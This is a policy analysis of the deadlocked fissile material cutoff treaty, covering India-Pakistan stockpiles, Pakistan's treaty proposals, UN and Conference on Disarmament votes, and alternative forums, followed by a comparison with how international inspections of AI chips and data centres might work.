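India's lead over Pakistan in weapon plutonium has shrunk from 0.4 tonnes to 0.11 tonnes. The remaining lead is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate for either country, so Pakistan may already be ahead. If India's reactor-grade plutonium is also counted, its lead has roughly doubled, from 5.4 tonnes to 11.4 tonnes. Better information may account for some of these changes, but it is unlikely to explain why one lead shrank while the other grew.

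There are good reasons to treat reactor-grade plutonium as a separate category. Podvig thinks India is unlikely to use it directly in weapons. But India has not committed to keeping it out of weapons, and an advanced weapon state could build effective warheads from it.

India could also use the plutonium indirectly, as fuel for a breeder reactor. The reactor would burn it in the core and produce weapon-grade plutonium in uranium placed around the core. India began loading fuel into its first large breeder in March 2024. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries* describes the reactor-grade stock as a strategic one that India could use in this way. But the breeder's output would limit how fast India could make weapon material, so 11 tonnes of breeder fuel are not equivalent to 11 tonnes ready for warheads.

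Some Pakistani estimates also count plutonium that India has not yet separated from its spent fuel. The newspaper *Dawn* reported one estimate, based partly on this plutonium, of enough material for 2,000 Indian warheads. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) objected that this plutonium can't be used in a weapon until the fuel is reprocessed, which is expensive and which India has struggled to do consistently.

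Outsiders know the size of the disputed stock only roughly. An earlier estimate by the International Panel on Fissile Materials put it at 9.9 tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium, plus or minus 5.3 tonnes. That margin of error is more than eight times Pakistan's entire plutonium stock.

### Adding the uranium

When Pakistan complains about plutonium, it leaves out its largest stock of weapon material, about 5.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU). Analysts believe that India makes HEU only for submarine reactors. The table converts uranium and plutonium into significant quantities so that they can be compared, on the assumption that Pakistan's HEU is 90 per cent uranium-235.

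| Material, in significant quantities | Pakistan | India |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium for weapons | 78 | 91 |
| HEU for weapons | 198 | 0 |
| Total for weapons | 276 | 91 |
| Reactor-grade plutonium | 0 | About 1,400 |

Pakistan has about three times as much weapon material as India under the usual definition. If the definition includes reactor-grade plutonium, India has more than five times as much as Pakistan.

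The estimate of Pakistan's HEU is uncertain, but even if Pakistan's stocks were at the bottom of their estimated ranges and India's weapon plutonium were at the top, Pakistan would still have more weapon material, with roughly 190 significant quantities to India's 110. Adding India's naval HEU would not close the gap at the central estimates. India has about 6 tonnes of it, enriched to 30 to 40 per cent, which would add between 70 and 100 significant quantities, and India would probably want to enrich it further before using it in a weapon.

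India has moved slightly ahead of Pakistan in finished weapons, even though Pakistan has more of the material that analysts count as available for them. In 2014, independent estimates were 100 to 120 warheads for Pakistan and 90 to 110 for India. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's 2026 estimates, as reported by ThePrint, are 170 for Pakistan and 190 for India.

Pakistan can reasonably argue that its security depends on more than the size of fissile material stocks, and it also cites India's advantage in conventional forces. But its public case against the treaty is specifically about unequal stocks, and that case depends heavily on counting reactor-grade plutonium.

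### The treaty Pakistan wants

In 2014 Pakistan listed the stocks it wanted a treaty to cover, and in 2015 it developed the list into a working paper, *Elements of a Fissile Material Treaty (FMT)*. The paper drops the word "cutoff" and treats each kind of material differently.

| Material | Existing stock | New production |
|---|---|---|
| In deployed warheads or stored warhead components | Left alone until talks on abolishing nuclear weapons | Banned |
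| Held in reserve for weapons | Balanced reductions, regional or global | Banned |
| From retired warheads | Inspected, with no return to weapons | Banned |
| Declared excess to weapon needs | Inspected | Banned |
| For naval reactors | Inspected | Allowed under inspection |
| For civil use | Inspected | Allowed under inspection |

The second row is aimed at India. It includes anything produced in an uninspected plant, "military or otherwise", unless the owner has assigned it to civil or naval use. India would have to either declare its reactor-grade plutonium civil and let inspectors monitor it, or call it a reserve and negotiate reductions. Either way, India could not keep all of it outside the treaty as an undeclared option.

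Pakistan would give up much less. The paper exempts weapon material once it is in a warhead or a component. Commenting on the 2014 version, the International Panel on Fissile Materials suggested that Pakistan might intend to keep its entire stock in those forms. Because the two arsenals were then similar in size, the panel thought the plan would in effect give Pakistan the parity it wanted.

The exemption for components would also weaken the plan as a disarmament measure. A government that expected the treaty could cast its reserve plutonium into warhead parts before the treaty took effect, and those parts would be exempt from reduction. Russia could do this on a much larger scale than Pakistan. To prevent this, negotiators would need a cut-off date for components or declarations of how much material they contain. Pakistan's paper provides for neither.

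The paper also gives no formula for "balanced" reductions. Pakistan wants them to correct existing asymmetries, so equal percentage cuts would presumably not be enough. A common ceiling would suit Pakistan better, but its effect would depend on whether it covered only plutonium or uranium as well. A combined ceiling for South Asia could require Pakistan to make the larger cut if weapon material is counted the way analysts usually count it.

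Pakistan's other terms would make the treaty hard to bring into force and easy to obstruct. Every state that produces fissile material would have to ratify, so India, Israel or North Korea could keep the treaty from taking effect. A new inspectorate would answer to an executive council that gave the major stakeholders permanent seats and took all decisions by consensus. If Pakistan and India were both members, each could block a finding against itself. Pakistan would send unresolved cases to the General Assembly because the five weapon states can veto action in the Security Council, but members of the executive council could block a case in much the same way before it reached the Assembly.

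### Is Pakistan buying time?

A rival explanation is that Pakistan blocks the talks so it can keep producing fissile material. Its behaviour fits this explanation. When it demanded a new mandate in 2014, it had recently started its third plutonium production reactor and was building a fourth, and all four now operate. On the estimates above, its weapon plutonium has more than tripled since then and its HEU has grown by about three quarters. The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse* reports that the Stockholm institute expects the stockpile and the arsenal to keep growing over the next decade, though forecasts vary.

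Pakistan's demands have grown while India's lead in weapon plutonium has shrunk. If that lead were the real obstacle, Pakistan should now find negotiations easier to accept.

Pakistan doesn't deny that it is producing fissile material. It says that its weapons serve only security and defence, and that the states urging it to stop production stopped their own only after making more than they needed. In its 2015 paper it offered to negotiate at once on nuclear disarmament, weapons in space and assurances to non-nuclear states, and to help find a new mandate for a fissile material treaty. But the paper doesn't give a stockpile size at which Pakistan would consider the balance restored and stop production.

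Buying time may not be the whole explanation. Munir Akram made the argument about stocks in 1998, when Pakistan had hardly begun to accumulate plutonium. Pakistan could also protect its production without blocking the start of talks. Rademaker estimated that a verifiable treaty would take well over five years to negotiate and ratify. Pakistan could keep producing fissile material throughout that time, then reject the text in the Conference or refuse to sign it. Blocking the start would help mainly by sparing Pakistan the pressure to suspend production during the talks.

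The two explanations can both be true, since a government that believes it is behind has a reason to produce more. If India put its reactor-grade plutonium under inspection and Pakistan still refused to negotiate, Pakistan's argument about stocks would look much more like a pretext.

### Would different inspections change its mind?

At least on paper, Pakistan accepts inspectors in plants. Its 2015 proposal favours comprehensive verification, which would cover the whole nuclear industry. It also favours using the IAEA's broad category of special fissionable material, with neptunium and americium added. Pakistan argues there that neither technology nor cost prevents comprehensive verification, and that the choice between comprehensive and focused verification is "purely a political decision". The Brookhaven study gives some support to the cost argument, since focused verification would save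 relatively little.

Pakistan gives up nothing by asking for heavier inspections while there are no negotiations. In practice, it accepts IAEA safeguards only on particular sites and has no Additional Protocol, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Pakistan*. Still, given that demand, governments that want focused verification can't expect to win Pakistan over by making inspections lighter.

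Even comprehensive verification would not be enough if the Conference offered it only for material produced after the treaty took effect. Inspectors would follow new plutonium from India's reactors, but India could still withhold from inspection the 11 tonnes it had already separated, so Pakistan's central complaint would remain.

Even a focused treaty would help Pakistan more than its public statements suggest. Separating plutonium from old spent fuel counts as new production, so inspections at India's reprocessing plants would cover the plutonium behind the most alarming Pakistani estimates. A treaty limited to weapon-grade material would not cover it, which gives Pakistan a strong reason to oppose that definition. India's stock of reactor-grade plutonium has grown by about 6 tonnes since 2014, nearly ten times Pakistan's total plutonium stock. If that plutonium is as dangerous as Pakistan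 claims, the deadlock has hurt Pakistan too.

The inspections most likely to affect Pakistan's position would be at India's plutonium stores, and they would amount to a limited agreement on existing stocks. Podvig suggests a transparency arrangement that would show India was not using its reactor-grade plutonium in weapons but would still let India fuel breeder reactors with it. Inspectors would also need to track the plutonium bred in those reactors. Otherwise, India could use monitored reactor-grade plutonium to produce weapon-grade plutonium that no one monitored.

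Such an arrangement would not meet Pakistan's demand that other countries stop nuclear cooperation with India, and India would want something in return, perhaps openness about Pakistan's highly enriched uranium. Neither government has shown much interest in going first. In December 2023 the General Assembly called on states that possess or produce fissile material for weapons to take transparency and confidence-building measures among themselves. India and Pakistan were among the five states that voted against that paragraph of the resolution.

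## Who else has held up the talks, and could another forum take them over?

Pakistan denies that it is the only obstacle in the Conference on Disarmament. It is right about the decade before 2009, when other members caused most of the delay. Since then, only Pakistan has said openly that it will not let negotiations begin, but several other states have given little sign that they want talks to start.

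### The 1998 committee and weapons in space

Only one committee has ever met to negotiate the treaty. The Conference set it up on 11 August 1998, chaired by the Canadian ambassador Mark Moher, and it had less than a month to work. The Conference's committees lapse when the annual session ends, and members must agree again to revive them, which they could not do in 1999.

China also held up the talks by insisting that the Conference negotiate a ban on weapons in space alongside the cutoff treaty. It linked the two because the United States was planning missile defences, and China might need more plutonium if those defences threatened its small arsenal. The United States was willing to discuss space but not to negotiate about it. China held out until August 2003, when it accepted discussions. Within a year, the United States started a new dispute by announcing that it no longer believed in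 inspections for the cutoff treaty.

China and Russia have continued to raise the subject of weapons in space. In 2008 they presented a draft treaty against placing weapons there, and in December 2025 the General Assembly voted 123 to 52, with 5 abstentions, to urge an early start to work based on an updated version. Britain, France and the United States had opposed the resolution in committee. American officials have objected that the draft treaty has no means of verification and does not cover weapons launched from the ground.

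Pakistan, which also wants talks on the space treaty, reasonably calls the Conference's priorities selective, since the Western weapon states want consensus for talks on fissile material while withholding it for talks on space. But all the members, including China and Pakistan, accepted that imbalance when they adopted the 2009 programme of work. The dispute over space therefore explains the deadlock of 1999 to 2003 much better than the one since 2009.

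### Who votes for the treaty

In 1993 the General Assembly called for the treaty without a vote. It now votes on the subject almost every year, and the majority in favour is still huge, though it has shrunk slightly. The table gives the results for the UN General Assembly's *Treaty banning the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons* (2017), its 2024 successor, and the 2025 decision. The 2025 figures come from Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

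| Year | In favour | Against | Abstaining | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 182 | 1 | 4 | 97% |
| 2024 | 176 | 2 | 8 | 95% |
| 2025 | 166 | 2 | 9 | 94% |

Most of the drop between 2024 and 2025 came from absences, because nine fewer states voted. The earlier drop reflects a small but real loss of support.

The UN General Assembly's 2025 decision is one sentence long and only puts the treaty on the agenda for the following autumn. Even so, Israel, Pakistan and Iran asked for a vote. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the text on 31 October by 167 votes to 2, with 8 abstentions. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only Britain, France and India voted in favour, according to the UN roll call. Pakistan voted against, and China, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States abstained.

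Ten states withheld their support, and eight of them are members of the Conference, where any one of them could prevent negotiations. Iran, which cast the other vote against, is among the eight. Even if Pakistan dropped its objection, the talks could not start without the agreement of seven other governments that would not endorse an agenda item.

Abstaining on an agenda item is still much milder than blocking a negotiation. The same eight states joined the 2009 consensus. Cuba abstained in 2025 because it wants a stronger treaty that also covers existing stocks. Pakistan is the only member to have declared that it will refuse any mandate that leaves stocks out. The votes show that Pakistan may not be the last obstacle, but ending its opposition could still make a difference.

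The American abstention is the most surprising, because the United States proposed the treaty. It also broke with the majority in 2004, after rejecting inspections. American support has depended a good deal on who was president.

### India, Israel and Russia

India voted in favour, and it supports negotiations in the Conference on a treaty limited to future production, which would not cover the plutonium it has already separated. But it has declined to stop production in the meantime, and while Pakistan blocks the talks, India does not have to say how much inspection of its reactors and reprocessing plants it would accept.

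India and Pakistan took opposite sides over the treaty in 2025, but in 2023 both had opposed a more concrete measure, the Assembly's call, in resolution 78/28, for transparency. China and Russia also opposed it.

Israel has a different reason for caution. It neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, and inspections of its reactor and reprocessing plant at Dimona would make that policy very hard to maintain. In 1998 Israel let the Conference set up the negotiating committee, but according to Israeli press reports, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu privately told President Clinton that Israel would never sign the treaty. If those reports are right, Israel had decided that it could safely let negotiations start, since it could refuse to sign the treaty and avoid the blame for blocking the talks.

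Russia has supported a treaty in principle, provided that it covers only future production. Pakistan wants it to cover existing stocks too, so a mandate rewritten to satisfy Pakistan would probably lose the support of Russia and India. This conflict may be the most serious difficulty in the Conference, because it would remain even if every government negotiated in good faith.

### The Conference since 2022

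The Conference on Disarmament has no separate agenda item for the cutoff treaty. Its *Agenda for the 2026 session* (2026) repeats the previous year's eight headings, and delegations raise the treaty under the broad ones on nuclear disarmament and preventing nuclear war. The lack of a separate item is not an obstacle in itself, since the president usually states that members may take up any issue within the agenda if they all agree.

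Since the Conference's members don't agree, they have tried discussion instead of negotiation. In March 2022 the Conference set up five "subsidiary bodies" to discuss everything on its agenda. In the decision, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a collection of official documents, the Conference acknowledged a "longstanding impasse on the commencement of negotiations on any agenda item". Its report on that year gives the session dates and the presidents' names, but not what anyone discussed.

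The next attempt went better. On 13 June 2024, almost five months into the session, the Conference set up five bodies along the same lines. Each could report only what all its members accepted, and the Conference then had to adopt each report by consensus. It adopted all five reports on 15 August.

In 2025 the bodies started much earlier, on 30 January, but achieved less. The bodies on nuclear disarmament and on preventing nuclear war each met for eight half-days. Their coordinators then revised each draft report five times, more often than for any of the other three bodies. The Conference on Disarmament (2025) told the General Assembly that members had "extensively discussed areas of possible convergence", but did not record adopting any of the five reports. It asked its presidents to consult over the winter so that substantive work could resume early in 2026.

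In February 2026 Russia, not Pakistan, objected to repeating the arrangement. The dispute was over whether to hold discussions, which are several steps short of a negotiation. The session ended in September, under Pakistan's presidency, without any negotiation on the cutoff treaty. The presidency rotates alphabetically, so Pakistan's turn did not reflect a change in any state's position.

Members also use the consensus rule to block requests from non-members. In 2025 the Conference on Disarmament approved 16 of 32 requests from non-members to take part in its work, compared with 22 of 39 the year before. Twenty-eight countries that have applied for full membership since 1982 are still waiting. Many governments that the treaty would bind therefore have no say in whether the Conference negotiates it, and some cannot attend.

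### Work outside the Conference

The General Assembly has kept technical work going by appointing groups of experts, which it can do by majority vote. After the group of 2014 and 2015, it set up the High-level Expert Preparatory Group, which met in 2017 and 2018. Like the first group, it had 25 members and did not include Pakistan or Israel. Its report, A/73/159, set out options for each possible part of a treaty, along with considerations for future negotiators. The report is a good list of the decisions they would face, but it does not choose between the options.

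Japan tried a more political approach in 2024, when it launched the FMCT Friends, a dozen governments that promised to keep attention on the treaty. Britain, France and the United States joined. China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea did not, so most members had already stopped producing fissile material for weapons or had never started. The American abstention in 2025 suggests that membership commits a government to little.

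A similar group, made up of 18 states and the European Union, sponsored *Towards a treaty banning the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons*, a working paper for the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Britain was the only nuclear-armed state to sponsor it in its own name, though France is a member of the European Union. Another campaigning group, the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, has twelve members, none of them nuclear-armed. Its *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* mentions its earlier paper on the cutoff treaty.

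The 2026 NPT review conference failed (Arms Control Association, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026), as the previous two had in 2015 and 2022. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds that the parties were still divided in November over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

Because of the failure, the parties' last agreed call for negotiations on the cutoff treaty dates from 2010. In 2000 they had hoped the Conference would finish the treaty within five years. The failure does limited direct damage, because a successful review would not have bound India, Israel or Pakistan. It may do more harm indirectly, because non-weapon states now have another reason to doubt that the weapon states will keep their disarmament promises, and therefore to insist that a new treaty cover existing stocks.

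### Taking the treaty elsewhere

Supporters could try to negotiate the treaty outside the Conference. Other forums would avoid Pakistan's veto, but they couldn't make Pakistan sign.

| Route | Who would probably take part | What would be verified |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | Most non-weapon states; few nuclear-armed states | Whatever the majority wrote, but only in states that joined |
| Treaty among willing states | Non-weapon states, Britain, France, perhaps the United States | Mostly plants that inspectors already cover or may choose to inspect |
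| Talks among the five weapon states | At most those five | Potentially almost all the enrichment capacity in nuclear-armed states, but nothing in India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea |
| Declared moratoria | Four weapon states now; China could join | Nothing, unless a state invites inspectors |

The General Assembly could start negotiations by majority vote. One precedent is the treaty banning nuclear tests, which India blocked in the Conference in 1996. Australia took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The treaty has set a strong norm against testing, but India, Pakistan and North Korea have still not signed it. It has never entered into force, because its terms require ratification by 44 named states, including those three.

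The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, is a more encouraging case. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it in 2013, but the Assembly adopted it by vote within days, and it took effect the next year. It needed ratification by any 50 states, so the three objectors could not delay it. A cutoff treaty could copy that rule, but it might then take effect without any of the states that make material for weapons.

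Something similar happened with the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Its supporters negotiated it under the Assembly's authority, and no nuclear-armed state has joined. In 2025 the annual resolution supporting it passed by 119 votes to 45, with 12 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will. A cutoff treaty would start with far more support than that. But non-weapon states would have most of the votes in the negotiation, and many of them want comprehensive verification and limits on existing stocks. The more of this the text included, the fewer nuclear-armed states would be likely to accept it.

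Moving the talks could also drive away states that now say they support the treaty. China, India and Russia have all insisted on negotiating in the Conference. Cuba called it the only suitable forum when explaining its abstention in 2025, according to a UN transcript. Some of these governments may prefer the Conference because nothing can pass there without their consent, a reasonable concern for a state whose most sensitive plants the treaty would open to inspection.

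**A treaty among willing states** would avoid that problem by leaving out the unwilling. Britain and France are the most likely nuclear-armed members, since they support the treaty and stopped production long ago. But verification would gain little from their joining. Based on the plant capacities given earlier, they have about a fifth of the enrichment capacity in nuclear-armed states, and inspectors already visit all of it. If the United States joined, the share would rise to 29 per cent, and inspection of its Urenco plant would become a binding duty instead of a voluntary offer. Russia and China, with about 70 per cent between them, would still be outside.

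A treaty without the difficult states would not stop any current production. It could turn two or three moratoria into legal obligations and let inspectors test their methods at old reprocessing plants and on naval fuel, where they have the least experience. Other states could join later. The risk is that the treaty becomes an excuse to stop trying to bring in the difficult states.

**Talks among the five weapon states** would involve the countries with more than 99 per cent of the enrichment capacity in nuclear-armed states and about four fifths of the reprocessing capacity. An agreement could bring inspectors into the Russian and Chinese plants that matter most to other governments. But the talks would leave out all the states known or believed to be still producing material for weapons.

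There is still an argument for starting with the five. Because India watches China's arsenal and Pakistan watches India's, a verified Chinese halt would remove one of India's reasons to keep producing, and an Indian halt would weaken Pakistan's case. This may not work, since India has other reasons to keep the option of producing more, and Pakistan's demands now extend well beyond Indian production. The five also seem a long way from such an agreement. Three of them abstained on the 2025 decision, and non-weapon states would object to a private bargain in which the weapon states chose their own inspections.

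Ford's treaty for eight states would, in principle, be a better fit because it would add India, Israel and Pakistan. But it would need Pakistan's consent, which the Conference lacks.

### China and the moratorium

**Declared moratoria** are the quickest step to take and the easiest to reverse. Four of the weapon states have declared one, and in 2026 the United States complained that China had not. China has long argued that moratoria can't be verified and would distract governments from negotiating the treaty.

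The first part of that answer is true of the four existing moratoria, none of which gives inspectors any new rights, but it is a better argument for adding inspections than for having no moratorium. The second part is less persuasive because there are no negotiations under way to distract from. China also voted against the 2023 paragraph on transparency, which called for the kind of openness that would make a moratorium more credible.

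If China has really stopped production, it would give up only the option to start again if it made a declaration. Other governments would care less about the statement itself than about what it covered and how they could check it. If it also covered the plutonium from the two CFR-600 reactors and the plants at Jinta, and came with figures and IAEA visits, they would learn more about China's intentions than they can learn about any state's intentions from its present moratorium.

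## How far does the dispute apply to inspecting the leading AI states?

The most advanced AI is concentrated in the United States and China, so an international limit on it would have little effect unless inspectors could inspect both. On paper, the cutoff treaty looks like the closest precedent. It would send international inspectors into the production plants of the leading nuclear states, under rules meant to be the same for all. A version limited to new production would also let those states keep their lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poorer model because it requires comprehensive inspections only in states without nuclear weapons.

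AI researchers have mostly studied other precedents. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews non-proliferation treaties, limits on American and Soviet or Russian weapons, and test bans, but not the cutoff treaty, under which no inspections have ever taken place. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) comes closer, since it proposes treating advanced AI chips as governments treat enriched uranium. But the proposal is meant to keep chips from rogue actors, and export controls can serve that purpose without inspectors in the leading states.

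In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a proposed AI treaty, Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the chemical and biological weapons conventions and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying gases to show that states have done similar things before. Scher also warns against concluding that an AI treaty would be normal.

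### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention already does much of what the cutoff treaty would do. It has been in force since 1997 and gives no state special rights. Its inspectors watched Russia destroy about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and the United States about 28,000 tonnes. They also inspect commercial plants that could make ingredients for weapons. Baker counts it as one of only two major post-war arms control agreements outside the nuclear field that require verification.

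But Russia and the United States had agreed to give those weapons up. Leading AI states want more computing power, and inspectors would have to keep working in data centres that the owners want to run at full capacity. In this respect the cutoff treaty is closer to the AI case, because nuclear-armed states would keep their warheads and go on running enrichment and reprocessing plants for permitted uses.

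The convention has also had trouble with chemical weapons that states may be hiding. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017. In March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in England, and Britain held Russia responsible. The convention allows governments to request challenge inspections when they have such suspicions, but none did in its first 25 years.

The convention is therefore better evidence that powerful states will admit inspectors, while the cutoff dispute shows more about what states argue over when they intend to keep an advantage.

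### Baker's case for optimism

Baker considered rules on training, in which developers build a model by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips. Leading states might agree, for example, that certain high-risk training runs need an independent safety auditor's approval. Mechanisms built into the chips would help show whether a company had complied. Inspectors would check that the chips were where their owners said and that nobody had tampered with them.

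Baker found some grounds for confidence in the nuclear record. The strongest verification system in each of the three groups of treaties had no known major failure and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Older safeguards, designed around declared plants, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. The evidence is thin, however, because few serious violations are known to have been attempted and the record would not include undiscovered ones.

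Baker expected three main obstacles to AI inspections: secrecy, cost and the lack of precedents. States had overcome comparable obstacles before. Nearly all of them disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy plants, and Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Rough calculations suggest that the direct cost of inspecting large data centres would be no more than states already accept for nuclear safeguards. To address the lack of precedents, Baker proposed starting with a limited system that governments could expand, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

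All this depended on preparation, above all on ways to inspect chips without exposing their users' data. The Trilateral Initiative shows that preparation alone is not enough, since its experts found no technical obstacle to monitoring secret plutonium but the governments still dropped the project. Baker's study sets aside such political reasons for failure, but acknowledges that states gave AI security a fairly low priority in 2023.

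### The comparison, part by part

| Cutoff treaty | AI counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment and reprocessing plants | Chip factories and data centres | Computing leaves no particles for inspectors to collect |
| Existing stocks | Installed chips and trained models | Chips age in years, and anyone with access can copy a model |
| Warhead designs | Model weights and training methods | A thief can run a stolen model without making any special material |
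| Naval fuel | Military computing | Military chips could keep training models |
| Pakistan | A state that fears being frozen behind | No AI negotiation yet needs that state's consent |

### Chip factories and data centres

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium, which inspectors at a large reprocessing plant can measure only to within about 1 per cent. Chips are separate objects, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends giving each one a unique identity number. Inspectors could then follow chips from the factory to the data centre and know exactly which ones had disappeared.

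Knowing where a chip is does not show what it has been used for. In a data centre, as in a centrifuge plant, the same machines can do permitted and forbidden work. Swipe samples can reveal the forbidden work at a centrifuge plant, but AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* points out that computations leave no such physical traces.

One answer is to make the forbidden work difficult. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, would ban large-scale training but let companies run existing models. When thousands of chips train a model together, they must constantly exchange results. Running a finished model usually needs much less traffic between machines, so limiting the speed of their connections could obstruct training while still allowing companies to run models. The members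 of the Hexapartite project did something similar when they kept valves and flanges out of their cascade areas. But training and running a model overlap. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, much of the computing goes into having the model attempt tasks, which looks a lot like ordinary use.

Inspectors could also monitor a data centre's power use, heat and network traffic from outside for clues about its work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), also from MIRI, proposes joint monitoring of the entrances, a method borrowed from the START treaty between Washington and Moscow, and estimates that it could be ready in less than two years. International inspectors would probably install their own cameras inside to watch the chips. These measures would show whether anyone had added, removed or altered chips, but not what the chips had calculated.

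Proposals for inspecting AI also divide between focused and comprehensive verification. MIRI's draft sets its threshold for a cluster at the equivalent of 16 H100s, Nvidia chips introduced in 2022. Two ordinary servers hold that many, and a data centre with 100,000 H100s would have 6,250 times as many. By contrast, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes inspecting only the largest clusters.

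Brookhaven's figures suggest that extending inspections to reactors and fuel factories would raise the cost only modestly. Computing may be different. With a threshold of 16 chips, inspectors would have far more places to search, because a university department or small company can own that many. But a high threshold could miss a state that divided its chips among many small sites. It would also need to be lowered regularly because, as Baker notes, better algorithms can reduce the computing needed for a dangerous model. The IAEA has no such reason to keep lowering its figure of 8 kg for plutonium.

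### Installed chips and trained models

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so less than 0.02 per cent of it decays in five years. A production ban would therefore barely reduce existing arsenals.

AI chips wear out or become uncompetitive within several years. If every chip lasted five years, a state with a million chips, evenly spread in age, would have 400,000 working chips three years after production stopped and none after five. Some real chips would last longer, but a ban on making chips would still gradually remove the existing stock, whereas a ban on making plutonium would preserve the inequality between stockpiles.

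During those years, leaving installed chips uninspected would do more damage than leaving old plutonium uninspected, because chips in a closed data centre can go on training new models, whereas stored plutonium does not produce more plutonium. MIRI's draft agreement therefore covers existing chips and would have inspectors verify how their owners use them. If a treaty covered only future production, as the United States and Russia prefer for fissile material, owners could keep using all of today's chips for the activities it was meant to stop.

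Trained models are harder still. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. A model with a trillion one-byte weights fits on a one-terabyte drive. Copying it leaves the original in place, so an inspector checking the declared files would find nothing missing.

Nothing like deferred verification, Podvig and Rodgers's plan for existing fissile material, would work for AI models, because models can be copied. The plan subtracts what leaves a closed store from a declared total, which works only because a kilogram of plutonium can't be in two places. A state could hand over a model, delete it in front of inspectors and keep another copy. An AI treaty could control the chips needed to run a model on a large scale, but it could hardly keep track of the models themselves.

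### Secrets in the data centre

AI companies and governments would want to protect model weights and training methods much as weapon states protect warhead designs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes limiting inspectors to checking randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring. They would not need to see the models, just as an inspector with a Geiger counter at a former military plant does not need to learn what a warhead is made of.

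More intrusive checks would raise the same central problem as the Trilateral Initiative. A device could examine the work on a chip and report only whether it complied, but the owner would need to be confident that the device wouldn't leak secrets, and the inspectors would need to be confident that its reports were accurate. A leak could also do more immediate harm than in the nuclear case, because a thief could run a stolen model's weights on ordinary AI hardware, while someone who stole a warhead design would still have to obtain plutonium or HEU.

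Whether inspectors need to see inside a model depends largely on what the rule limits. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that outside experts can check. It finds no comparable method for detecting harmful behaviour in an AI system before it occurs, because research into the inner workings of models has not produced evidence that experts would generally accept. This is a strong objection to a treaty banning dangerous capabilities, but it has less force against a limit on the amount of computing used in training, which inspectors could estimate from chips, time and electricity. The International Panel on Fissile Materials made a similar choice when it proposed safeguards on all new production of fissile material, whatever its purpose.

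Governments may refuse even limited access. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the United States rejected a verification method for the Biological Weapons Convention because it might expose proprietary information. The paper also predicts that states will accept more openness as they perceive greater risks.

### Military computing

A leading AI state would probably ask for an exemption for military computing, just as some navies need one for reactor fuel. Naval fuel is easier to exempt because, once it is in a submarine, a navy could hardly use it for a bomb without cutting open the boat and its reactor.

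A state could use the chips in a military data centre at any time for the training that the treaty restricted. It could also move a civil project there and call it defence work. Negotiators could limit the number of exempt chips and require regular proof that they were still at the declared site, but an army with enough of them could train a powerful model without removing any.

### A state that fears being frozen behind

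Pakistan says it will not accept a treaty that makes India's advantage permanent. China could make the same argument about chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. If each country promised to stop adding computing power, the United States would keep its advantage until the chips aged. An equal ceiling would require larger American cuts, so Washington would presumably resist it.

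Other states could have the same complaint against both countries. None has shown that it would block a treaty, and China may expect to catch up without one. Pakistan's behaviour also suggests such an objection may be hard to separate from a wish to keep building. But a state that fell behind because of American export controls would have a grievance much like Pakistan's over the Nuclear Suppliers Group's exemption for India.

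### Companies and rented computers

Most of the relevant data centres belong to companies. This complicates inspection, but international inspectors already work at company-owned sites, including Urenco's enrichment plants and commercial chemical plants. MIRI's draft agreement adds that governments have often monitored private facilities continuously.

Remote access is a bigger difference, because plutonium is useful only to whoever physically holds it, while a company in one country can rent chips in another. In November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Inspectors who counted only the chips on a state's territory could badly underestimate the computing power available to its companies and armed forces. They would also need customer records and the cooperation of the country hosting the data centre.

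### What Washington, Beijing and Moscow say

The United States has rejected international control of AI. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg urged governments to approach AI through the "lens of opportunity" instead of restriction. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that on 22 September President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his country would reject any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. The Bush administration rejected inspectors but still supported a ban on fissile material production, whereas Trump rejects international controls on AI, so for now inspectors would have nothing to verify.

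American companies have been more receptive. The day after Trump's speech, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to the Security Council that states develop systems to evaluate and verify advanced AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). No law or treaty obliges Anthropic or its competitors to admit foreign inspectors.

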